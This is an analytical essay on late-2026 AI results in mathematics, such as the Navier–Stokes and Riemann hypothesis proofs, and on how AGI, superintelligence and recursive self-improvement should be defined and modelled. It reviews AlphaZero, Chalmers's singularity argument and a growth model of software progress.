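Announcements like these reveal little about how often AI fails. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Bloom picked 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and difficult. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could read a stored collection of mathematics papers. An attempt counted only if it produced a proof or disproof that passed the checks in Lean.

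A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
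| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, so the successes were more expensive than they look. Astra made 172 attempts at the other 63 problems and solved none of them. It succeeded on every attempt at two of the problems it solved, which suggests that the choice of problem matters more than luck.

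The 3% score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. The written proof about unit distances ran to 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the written version could cite. On the other hand, Erdős had posed all of the problems, Bloom had selected them, and somebody had already stated them precisely, so the test measures how well AI solves important problems once people have found them.

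### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, although real fluids consist of molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or "blow-up". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

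The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one of them would settle it. Versions A and B state that a fluid's motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it, A in unlimited space and B in a space that repeats like wallpaper. Versions C and D state that the motion can break down in these spaces, but they allow a smooth outside force, such as an idealised propeller. C and D are easier to prove in one respect, because the mathematician can design the force as well as the starting motion.

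OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem on 8 September. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward, growing thinner and faster without limit while its total energy stays finite. The proof does not show whether this could happen without an external force.

OpenAI used an internal model that it calls significantly more capable than Astra. In the group that succeeded, about 10,000 agents worked at once and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

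OpenAI's researchers steered the agents heavily during those 88 hours. They had started the project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. When nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded.

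The agents' approach was not entirely new. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed a way to build a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each harmless on its own. But when they combined the layers, the outside force was no longer smooth, so their result did not solve the official problem. Quanta Magazine reports that the agents appear to have taken the missing step. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, was thrilled by the solution but called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

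The rumour that had prompted OpenAI concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had used several companies' models to solve a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had succeeded with a smooth force, because "almost nobody else I know of was working on it," according to a statement quoted by Live Science. Scientific American reported that he alleged OpenAI had entered the decisive prompt after learning about the pair's work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

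The Lean check gives strong grounds for believing the proof, but human checking has been slower. Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University told Science News in September that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve famous problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

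In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can also blow up with no outside force. If they are right, version A is false. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported on 25 November that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released, and that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the problem was stated correctly in the Lean code.

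### From 4,000 problems to the Riemann hypothesis

People gave the AI much less guidance in OpenAI's next release. In October, after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. Nearly every result came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

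If each group solved or advanced one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems, because the model and problems were different and OpenAI also counted significant progress as success. Many, but not all, of the proofs have Lean versions. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that one result, about the Riemann hypothesis, would have won a human an "instant Fields Medal".

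The Riemann hypothesis implies, roughly, that prime numbers are spread as evenly along the number line as they could be. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved it. He chose the approach, which started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step of Stepanov's method relies on calculus in a way that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations. By his account, Claude determined how many transformations were needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

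The Lean proof has about 17 million lines. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof a day later, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis, not the more general version that Alpöge says he has also proved.

No one fully understands the proof, including Alpöge. He admitted that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense", and he expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof in this state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but observed that having a proof is now different from understanding it.

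Mathematicians can be confident that Claude helped solve a problem posed in 1859, but they can't yet tell whether it formed a new concept in doing so, because they would have to find that concept in 17 million lines of code and understand it.

### When software cannot check the answer

Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean, which can't be used to check whether a finding in biology is right or to decide how to divide the credit for it. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. By that account, Claude may have contributed something important, but people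 had chosen the system and done years of work on it first.

AI research also depends on judgments that software can't easily make. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out similarly. The study covered only two questions, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. But the result fits OpenAI's data on its own research, in which agents do far more of the building than the high-level planning.

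An experiment can confirm an answer that nobody understands. A well-run trial can show that a drug works even if its inventor can't explain why. But a trial may take years, whereas specialists certified the Riemann proof in a day. Genewein and colleagues call this delay the Embodied Bottleneck. An AI can suggest new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but somebody has to test them in the physical world, where chemical reactions take time and heavy objects move slowly.

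Suppose a laboratory needs 40 rounds of experiments to find a better battery material. In each round, its scientists spend a week designing a sample and three weeks making and testing it, so the project takes 160 weeks. Even an AI that designed every sample instantly would cut this only to 120 weeks, because making and testing the samples would take as long as before. If the AI also chose samples so well that it needed only ten rounds, the project would take 30 weeks.

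Better judgment therefore helps much more than faster thinking in this example. The laboratory could also save time by testing many samples in parallel or simulating some of them. But if each round has to build on the last, the search takes at least as long as all the rounds combined. A system that proves hundreds of theorems in a month could still be slow at finding a new battery.

### The argument for an abstraction barrier

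Every result so far started from concepts that people already had. Alexander Lerchner, one of the Google DeepMind researchers who wrote *From AGI to ASI*, has argued that this is no coincidence. His hypothesis, the abstraction barrier, is that AI trained mainly on human writing may be unable to go beyond human concepts. It grew out of an argument about consciousness in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which PPC Land also describes. The argument goes roughly like this:

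1. The physical world is continuous and doesn't come divided into symbols.
2. A being that experiences the world forms concepts by picking out stable patterns in it.
3. The being then assigns symbols to its concepts. The word "force" has a meaning because people attached it to something they had already grasped.
4. Computation only rearranges symbols. However complex it becomes, it can't get back from a symbol to the experience behind it.
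5. Language models learn mostly from symbols that people have produced.
6. They can therefore recombine human concepts, but can't form fundamentally new ones. Any superhuman ability they have comes from speed and memory.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the conclusion with a thought experiment about a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reach general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

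The comparison is a little unfair, because no person from before Newton could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries, and many experiments, to get from Newton to Einstein. Demis Hassabis has proposed a fairer test, asking whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He said that today it clearly could not, as Isshiki (2026) recounts in a Japanese summary of *From AGI to ASI*.

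Hassabis gave that answer before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Those results make his answer less obvious, but they don't overturn it, because the models had trained on modern mathematics. The test would also be hard to run. Much less text survives from before 1905 than current models train on, so a model might fail only because it had too little training data. If any later physics had slipped into that data, a success would be suspect.

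Another argument for a barrier, which Genewein and colleagues attribute to N. Lawrence, concerns abstraction rather than experience. People take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much their brains can process, so they have to compress what they know into abstractions to plan and communicate. A computer can read several books in seconds, so it may never need to form such abstractions, or it may form very different ones. But a language model's weights can't store all of its training text word for word, so training puts some pressure on it to compress too.

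### Can AI get past the barrier?

Genewein and colleagues suggest that a system might form new concepts as people did, by learning from raw sensor data and acting on the world. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, without copying human games, which gives some reason to think that learning by interaction can go beyond human knowledge. But its designers gave it the rules, and a board game is far simpler than a physics laboratory.

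This proposal fits awkwardly with Lerchner's premises. If computation can never form concepts without a being that has experiences, then giving a computer cameras and robot arms won't help unless they also make it conscious. New training methods might overcome a weaker version of the barrier, which concerns systems trained mainly on human text, but the stronger version applies to every digital computer.

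The stronger version is also difficult to test. Suppose a program sorted millions of stars into groups and found one that no astronomer had noticed, and that membership of this group predicted how the stars would die. A defender of the barrier could reply that the program had only produced labels, and that the concept appeared when an astronomer understood them. That may be right about consciousness, but the useful part for science is the prediction, which would be just as accurate if the program had experienced nothing. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* notes in its 2026 abstract that people have asked the same question about animals and infants.

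Large groups of AI agents might make the barrier less important. Genewein and colleagues argue that millions of systems working together might outperform any human organisation, even if no single system rose above human level. The Navier–Stokes project is a small example of what a group can do. But agents that all run on the same model share the same concepts, and presumably the same blind spots. Adding more agents would speed up the search through ideas they already have, but wouldn't give them new ones. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much near-identical models can gain from working together.

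A more basic doubt is whether human concepts arise in the way the argument requires. Einstein drew on existing ideas to build general relativity, rather than starting from raw experience. He took the mathematics of curved spaces from Bernhard Riemann and others, with much help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and combined it with special relativity and the observation that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight. If that counts as forming a new concept, then forming a concept may be a matter of recombining old ones unusually well. Language models already recombine concepts, so on this view they would only need to get better at it.

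Defenders of the barrier can answer that none of Einstein's materials contained the idea that gravity *is* the curvature of space and time, and that nearly all of the countless ways he could have combined them were worthless. This explains why his achievement was hard, but it doesn't show that a computer couldn't carry out such a difficult search. The weaker version of the barrier therefore seems plausible for some current systems, while the case for the stronger version depends on a theory of consciousness that many people would reject.

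### Does new knowledge mark superintelligence?

Producing new knowledge does not require superintelligence. Martínez-Zoroa introduced the methods behind his approach to fluids in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, and much of that work proved fruitful. Ordinary scientists regularly make discoveries, and a machine as capable as a typical research mathematician would too. Such a machine would still be far below any usual standard for ASI.

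Producing new knowledge independently might still be above the standard for AGI. Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with the median human, who has never proved a new theorem, so by their definitions this ability would fall somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. If AGI is instead compared with skilled professionals in most fields, including research, it would have to produce new knowledge. Narrower systems can produce it too. AlphaEvolve found its method for multiplying grids of numbers, although it can't do most of what people do.

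Requiring independence doesn't fix this, because human scientists also depend on supervisors who suggest problems, colleagues who spot mistakes and referees who check results. A rule that disqualified an AI for solving a problem someone else posed would also disqualify most mathematicians. For example, OpenAI's agents didn't write the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, but neither did Alpöge or Buckmaster; Fefferman wrote it.

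Requiring a new concept would be a much stricter test. Few scientists have formed one as important as Newton's idea of universal gravitation, and there is no clear case of an AI doing so. Even if an AI did, that would not show it had exceeded human ability, since Newton was human.

The quantity of results is a better candidate for superhuman performance. No mathematician has produced 372 groups of results across so many branches of mathematics in so short a time, and if most of them hold up, OpenAI's model is superhuman at some kinds of mathematical research. But this count measures performance in only one field. An ASI would have to do as well in biology, engineering and social science, where it would often have to wait for experiments.

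## Whether the criteria draw one line or several

A system that was superhuman at mathematical research but ordinary at biology and engineering would produce new knowledge, a supposed mark of ASI, without being an ASI. The popular distinction has no category for such a system. It implies that a narrow system has none of the four properties, an AGI has only cross-domain transfer, and an ASI has transfer, recursive self-improvement, independent knowledge production and superhuman ability.

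The table scores six cases, three real and three imagined. "Superhuman level" means across virtually all domains.

| Case | Transfer | Self-improvement | New knowledge | Superhuman level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | Disputed | Yes, in chess | Only in three board games |
| A human scientist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A broad superhuman system with frozen weights | Yes | Only by building a successor | Yes | Yes |
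| A human-level AGI barred from AI research | Yes | Perhaps able, but not allowed | Depends which humans it matches | No |
| A million fast copies of a human-level AGI | Yes | If someone gives them the job | Probably | Possibly, as a group |
| The frontier models of autumn 2026 | Partly | Yes, under human direction | Yes, mainly in mathematics | Only in some domains |

The real cases are stronger evidence than the imagined ones, which can show only that one property doesn't logically imply another, because real systems already have some of the properties without others. Frontier models have even acquired them in the reverse of the expected order. They have solved problems that defeated specialists, while the evidence that they can transfer what they learn in open-ended work is still weak.

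Only the AGI barred from AI research could match the expected pattern for AGI exactly. It matches if "human-level" means the level of the median person, who makes no scientific discoveries, and if its developer keeps the ban.

### What AlphaZero learned

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) given the rules of each game and no examples of human play (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its neural network estimates, for a given position, which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network first suggested. Training then brings the network's estimates closer to the search's choices and to the final result of the game. As the network improves, so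 does the search, which then produces better examples for training the network.

AlphaZero started from random play and overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest.

It did this without transfer. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. The training method is fairly general, since almost the same settings worked for all three games, but nothing the shogi network learned carried over to Go.

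AlphaZero, a program that could only play chess, also found things that people didn't know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal workings for chess ideas. They kept an idea only if it contained information missing from human games and another program could learn from it. They gave puzzles based on these ideas to four top grandmasters, who found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples. In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Four players is a very small sample, and many of the ideas combine familiar chess concepts in unfamiliar ways.

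Whether AlphaZero improved itself recursively is disputed. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an example of improvement through data, since each version's games help to train the next while the program's design stays the same. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a stricter definition from Yudkowsky, under which recursive self-improvement must increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its skill at its task. AlphaZero doesn't meet this definition because its training method doesn't improve. The stricter definition seems more useful here, because under the looser one a board-game program would have the property that supposedly sets ASI apart.

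### Can a system with frozen weights be superintelligent?

Developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it. If such a model were superhuman at virtually everything, it would be an ASI by any performance definition, even though it would never change itself.

Freezing the weights would not rule out recursive self-improvement either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the process can take place across a research system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so no single AI has to rewrite itself. The frozen model could design a successor, which could design another.

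A better objection is that such a model may be impossible. Experts who work on one problem for ten years learn a great deal along the way, and a frozen model could keep what it learned only in notes. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage gives some reason to doubt that notes would be enough. But GPT-6 Astra got remarkably far in the ARC-AGI-3 games with a shorthand it made up, although each game is short compared with ten years of research.

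### Why self-improvement can't belong to ASI alone

An AGI might match the typical professional in every field, including AI research, while its developer blocks it from working on AI. If an ASI must actually improve AI, this AGI could meet that criterion after a change to its access settings, without becoming more capable. If an ASI only has to be able to improve AI, the AGI already meets the criterion.

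Human researchers make better AI, so a system equal to them can help to do the same. Genewein and colleagues think that AGI would plausibly speed up AI research even if it were no better at it than people are, because developers could run many copies at high speed. This argument requires an AGI that matches AI researchers, because one that matched only the median person at every task might contribute very little. But present models already contribute a good deal while falling short of most definitions of AGI, so an AGI that was only average at AI research would be surprising.

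Requiring an ASI to carry out all of AI development without people, rather than only help with it, still wouldn't separate ASI from AGI. Until recently, people did nearly all of that work themselves. If a laboratory has 5,000 employees, then 5,000 AGIs, each as good and as fast as the person it replaced, could in principle do everything the laboratory does, provided they coordinated as well as the employees did and had the same chips. No member of the group would be superhuman, and the group would be about as capable as one company, which is far below the level that Genewein and colleagues require of an ASI.

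Some classifications put self-improvement below AGI. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which adapts an astronomer's scale for ranking civilisations, puts "Self-Improving AI" at level 2, "Baby AGI" at level 3 and full AGI at level 4. To reach level 2, a system must improve for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain, with changes that auditors can inspect. The introductory website AISafety.info similarly describes a "seed AI" that is good enough at AI programming to start recursive self-improvement, which could lead to superintelligence, but that might not have to be an AGI at first.

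By Good's reasoning, we should expect any ASI to be able to improve AI, but that ability is poor evidence that a system is an ASI.

### Four routes to superintelligence

An ASI would be able to improve AI, but it need not arise through self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, and only one involves recursive improvement by definition.

Human engineers could keep scaling on their own, by training larger models on more data with more computing power. But more computing power doesn't necessarily bring more intelligence, because brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain and most progress comes from searching more cleverly. AlphaZero, for example, beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Developers may also run short of high-quality human text later this decade. The obvious remedy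 is to train models on data that earlier models produced, which Genewein and colleagues count as a form of recursive improvement. Continued scaling may therefore require some self-improvement.

A paradigm shift would replace today's methods with quite different ones, such as a new architecture or hardware that works more like neurons. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from refinements of existing methods, such as letting a model keep learning after release, and they think AGI itself will need some of these refinements. They consider paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. A person could discover the new method, as people discovered the current ones.

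Superintelligence could also emerge from a large group of AGIs. A fully automated corporation might solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, much as a research institute does now. Somebody might design such a group, or it might grow out of a market in which AI agents buy and sell services.

The million fast copies in the table combine scaling with group work. If each ran at 100 times human speed, together they would do 100 million person-years of thinking in a year. The group of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI would do 200,000 person-years in ten years if it had 20,000 members. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that such a leap would not be the step from AGI to ASI, even if each copy stayed at human level.

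That seems right if the copies are experts. If they match the median person, none of them can prove a new theorem, and because they are identical, the group has no exceptional member to give the hard problems to. Each copy could spend what felt like a century studying mathematics every year, but this helps only if it can retain what it studies. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) cites Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence: one that thinks like a faster human, one that works like a group of humans, and one that does what humans can't. The copies would clearly have speed and numbers, but it is much less certain that these would give them abilities that humans lack.

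The remaining pathway is recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues stress that the four pathways can run in parallel and that progress on one may help the others. A developer that had AGIs would have an obvious reason to use them for AI research, so an ASI developed without any self-improvement is possible but doesn't seem likely. This is a prediction about how companies will behave and doesn't follow from the definition of ASI.

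### Other ways to divide the territory

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by giving self-improvement its own category. They list seven kinds of strategically important AI, with separate entries for AGI, "Recursive AI" and "Superintelligence", and note that some of the seven "can arrive before or after AGI". A Recursive AI can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle", producing markedly more advanced systems without human input. They use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns only performance. They connect the two causally, writing that Recursive AI "could potentially lead to" superintelligence.

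Under these definitions, a system could automate all of AI research and still not be an AGI. For example, it might be unable to keep a musical beat, which is worth one point out of 100 in the AGI Score. A separate category for such systems is useful because a government worried about automated AI research would want to know about them even if they weren't AGIs.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre objects to the term "human-level AI" because people differ too much for there to be a human level. He instead defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A protein-folding program can be highly intelligent but not general, a chatbot can be general but need constant supervision, and a self-driving car can be autonomous but do only one thing. Full AGI has all three properties at or above the level of the best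 humans.

Autonomy appears in the popular distinction only as the word "independent" in "independent knowledge production." It should be a separate criterion, because two systems with the same knowledge and skill will have very different effects if one waits for instructions and the other runs a company.

Aguirre also places both supposed marks of ASI below superintelligence. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, he expects "real knowledge creation" from systems that perform most tasks at expert level, one step below full AGI. He thinks a runaway in AI capability is likely once AI matches human AI researchers at their work. He defines superintelligence by its ability to outperform collective human expertise. However, his standard for AGI is so high that it comes close to what Genewein and colleagues call ASI. He compares AGI to a large collection of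 top experts combined into one, and says no human has this type of intelligence.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. People don't seem to meet this definition, because programs can tell from a photograph of a retina whether somebody smokes and can work out a password from the sound of typing, and Yampolskiy doubts that unaided humans could learn to do either. An AGI in his sense can learn everything learnable, which in his view makes it superintelligent. He concludes that people are much further from AGI than AGI is from superintelligence.

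The second conclusion adds nothing to the first, because two identical things have no gap between them. Yampolskiy also claims that his definitions settle the debate over how fast AI will go from human level to superintelligence, in favour of a sudden jump. They can't, because a developer might still need 30 years to get from human-level AI to AGI in his sense. His argument is more useful as a warning about the transfer criterion. AGI can be at human level if "general" means able to learn what people can learn. But if it means able to learn anything at all, the criterion requires superhuman ability and no longer picks out a stage separate from superintelligence.

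### A claim about how systems get past human level

The popular distinction is easier to defend as a claim about causes. On this reading, AI can approach human level by learning from what people have written and done, but to get well past it, a system has to discover things people don't know and learn from those discoveries.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make a case of this kind in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended if the things it produces, such as designs, strategies or proofs, are both novel and learnable for a given observer. Suppose the observer has seen the first *t* products and tries to predict product *T*. The products are novel if, for any *T*, there is a later product that the observer would predict less well. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier products makes any later one easier to predict.

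Television static fails the test because, once a viewer knows that it is random, later static is no more surprising than earlier static. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary channels also fails, because although it is always surprising, what was on before does not help predict what comes next. A series of ever better aircraft designs would pass the test if the observer were an engineering student, but not if the observer were a mouse, which could learn nothing from them.

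Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as narrow but open-ended, because during training it kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. Language models trained on a fixed body of text are general but not open-ended, because an observer who learned all the patterns in that text would eventually find nothing new in their output. ASI needs both properties. Human knowledge and technology grow through open-ended invention, so a system that outdoes people at a wide range of tasks must be capable of it too. Hughes and colleagues also predicted that the gains from scaling up training on existing data would soon plateau, and that a system on its way to ASI would have to form its own ideas and test them against evidence.

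Later developments have partly supported them. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, in which models often practise on artificial tasks, have begun to cost as much as learning from general text, or more. Developers have thus moved some way from having models imitate people towards having them learn from their own attempts. The same change took Go programs beyond human players, although it works best where software can check the result.

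The defence has limits, because a system could exceed any individual by combining what different people already know. Yampolskiy argues that a single AI with all the abilities that separate programs had in 2020 would have outperformed any one person on average, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. Discovery is essential only if the system has to exceed something like a whole research field. The process also doesn't have to be strictly recursive or run without people. AlphaZero went beyond human knowledge of chess with a learning method that engineers designed and that it never changed.

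Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues accept that if a system's results become too complex for people to follow, they are no longer learnable, and the system stops being open-ended for human observers. A system whose results people could verify but not understand might therefore be far more capable than AlphaGo but less open-ended by the human standard. Hughes and colleagues see this as a reason to build systems that can explain their discoveries, since people can't give informed guidance to a system whose work they don't understand.

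The distinction also separates the level of capability a system has reached from the process that causes that level to change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the two separately. It places AGI at 0.50 and ASI at 0.80 on an arbitrary scale of capability, and measures the strength of recursive feedback with its own number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. In its fastest example, a system crosses the ASI threshold 0.45 years after the AGI threshold. The figures are illustrative, but in the model self-improvement affects how long a system takes to get from AGI to ASI and is not part of the definition of either.

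## The argument that human-level AI leads to superintelligence

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at every such activity could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

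That doesn't quite follow. A machine could be better than any human at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself, just as a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't train a stronger one. Good's argument also needs to assume that a machine better than the first ultraintelligent one is possible, and that the first is clever enough to design it.

"Unquestionably" is also too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process is limited by something that grows slowly, such as the supply of chips.

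Good also starts from a machine that is already superhuman and leaves out how AI gets there from human level. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a longer chain, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the premises needed to argue that such a chain would occur.

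### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at human level or above, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument goes:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

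Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue.

The first premise is true only if a machine can match human intelligence and people can build such a machine. Chalmers argues that the brain is a kind of machine, which engineers could in principle imitate. He also argues that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well.

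The second premise needs what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which is one that people can improve to make better AI. Having a child reliably produces a human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because it doesn't show the parents how to make the next child cleverer. Current AI methods look more extendible, because developers can add computing power or improve the algorithms. But learning from human writing may stop helping near the level of the best human writers. If so, AI+ would need a different method from the one that produced AGI.

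The third premise is the most demanding, because the improvement has to happen many times. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent system is correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. But if the gains shrink fast enough, the series levels off, perhaps far short of AI++.

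Defeaters limit what the argument can predict. If every government agreed to stop at human-level AI and enforced the agreement, there would be no superintelligence, but all of Chalmers's premises could still be true.

### A model of the feedback loop

Chalmers's argument leaves the speed of improvement open. Economists have a standard way of modelling it, which they originally developed for ordinary technological progress.

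Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips. Suppose AI does all the research. Doubling S then doubles the research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of S takes more research than the last. The returns to research, r, measure how these two effects compare. They are the number of times S doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. On these assumptions,

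growth rate of S = k × S^(1 − 1/r)

where k is a constant that sets the starting pace. To derive this, write R for the total research so far, in units that make S = R^r. R grows at a rate proportional to S, and a little calculus gives the formula.

Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. At r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.41 / 2 = 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

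| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings (months) | Time until software is about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | 24.6 years |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months in total. This is hyperbolic growth, and Genewein and colleagues trace its appearance in discussions of AI self-improvement to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and S grows exponentially. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

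However, S keeps rising even when r is below 1. At r = 0.8, software still becomes a thousand times better in about 25 years. Superintelligence therefore doesn't require r to stay above 1 for a sustained period, as an intelligence explosion does. Someone who expects the feedback loop to slow down could still accept Chalmers's conclusion but expect superintelligence to take longer.

### Where the model goes wrong

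No real system can reach infinity in 41 months. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't get more out of the same chips forever. Nobody knows how much software can improve before then.

The formula also has no minimum time for a step, whereas the largest training runs can take three months or more. At r = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months and the sixth about two. Developers might shorten the steps by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by making training more efficient. If every doubling took at least three months, S could not become infinite in a finite time, but it could still grow 16-fold a year.

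A more serious problem is that S stands for two different things. Better software can make an AI model cheaper to run, which gives a laboratory more AI researchers, or it can make training more effective, which gives it cleverer ones. The mathematical model treats these as interchangeable, but even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI research measure training efficiency, although the number of copies a laboratory can run depends on the cost of running them.

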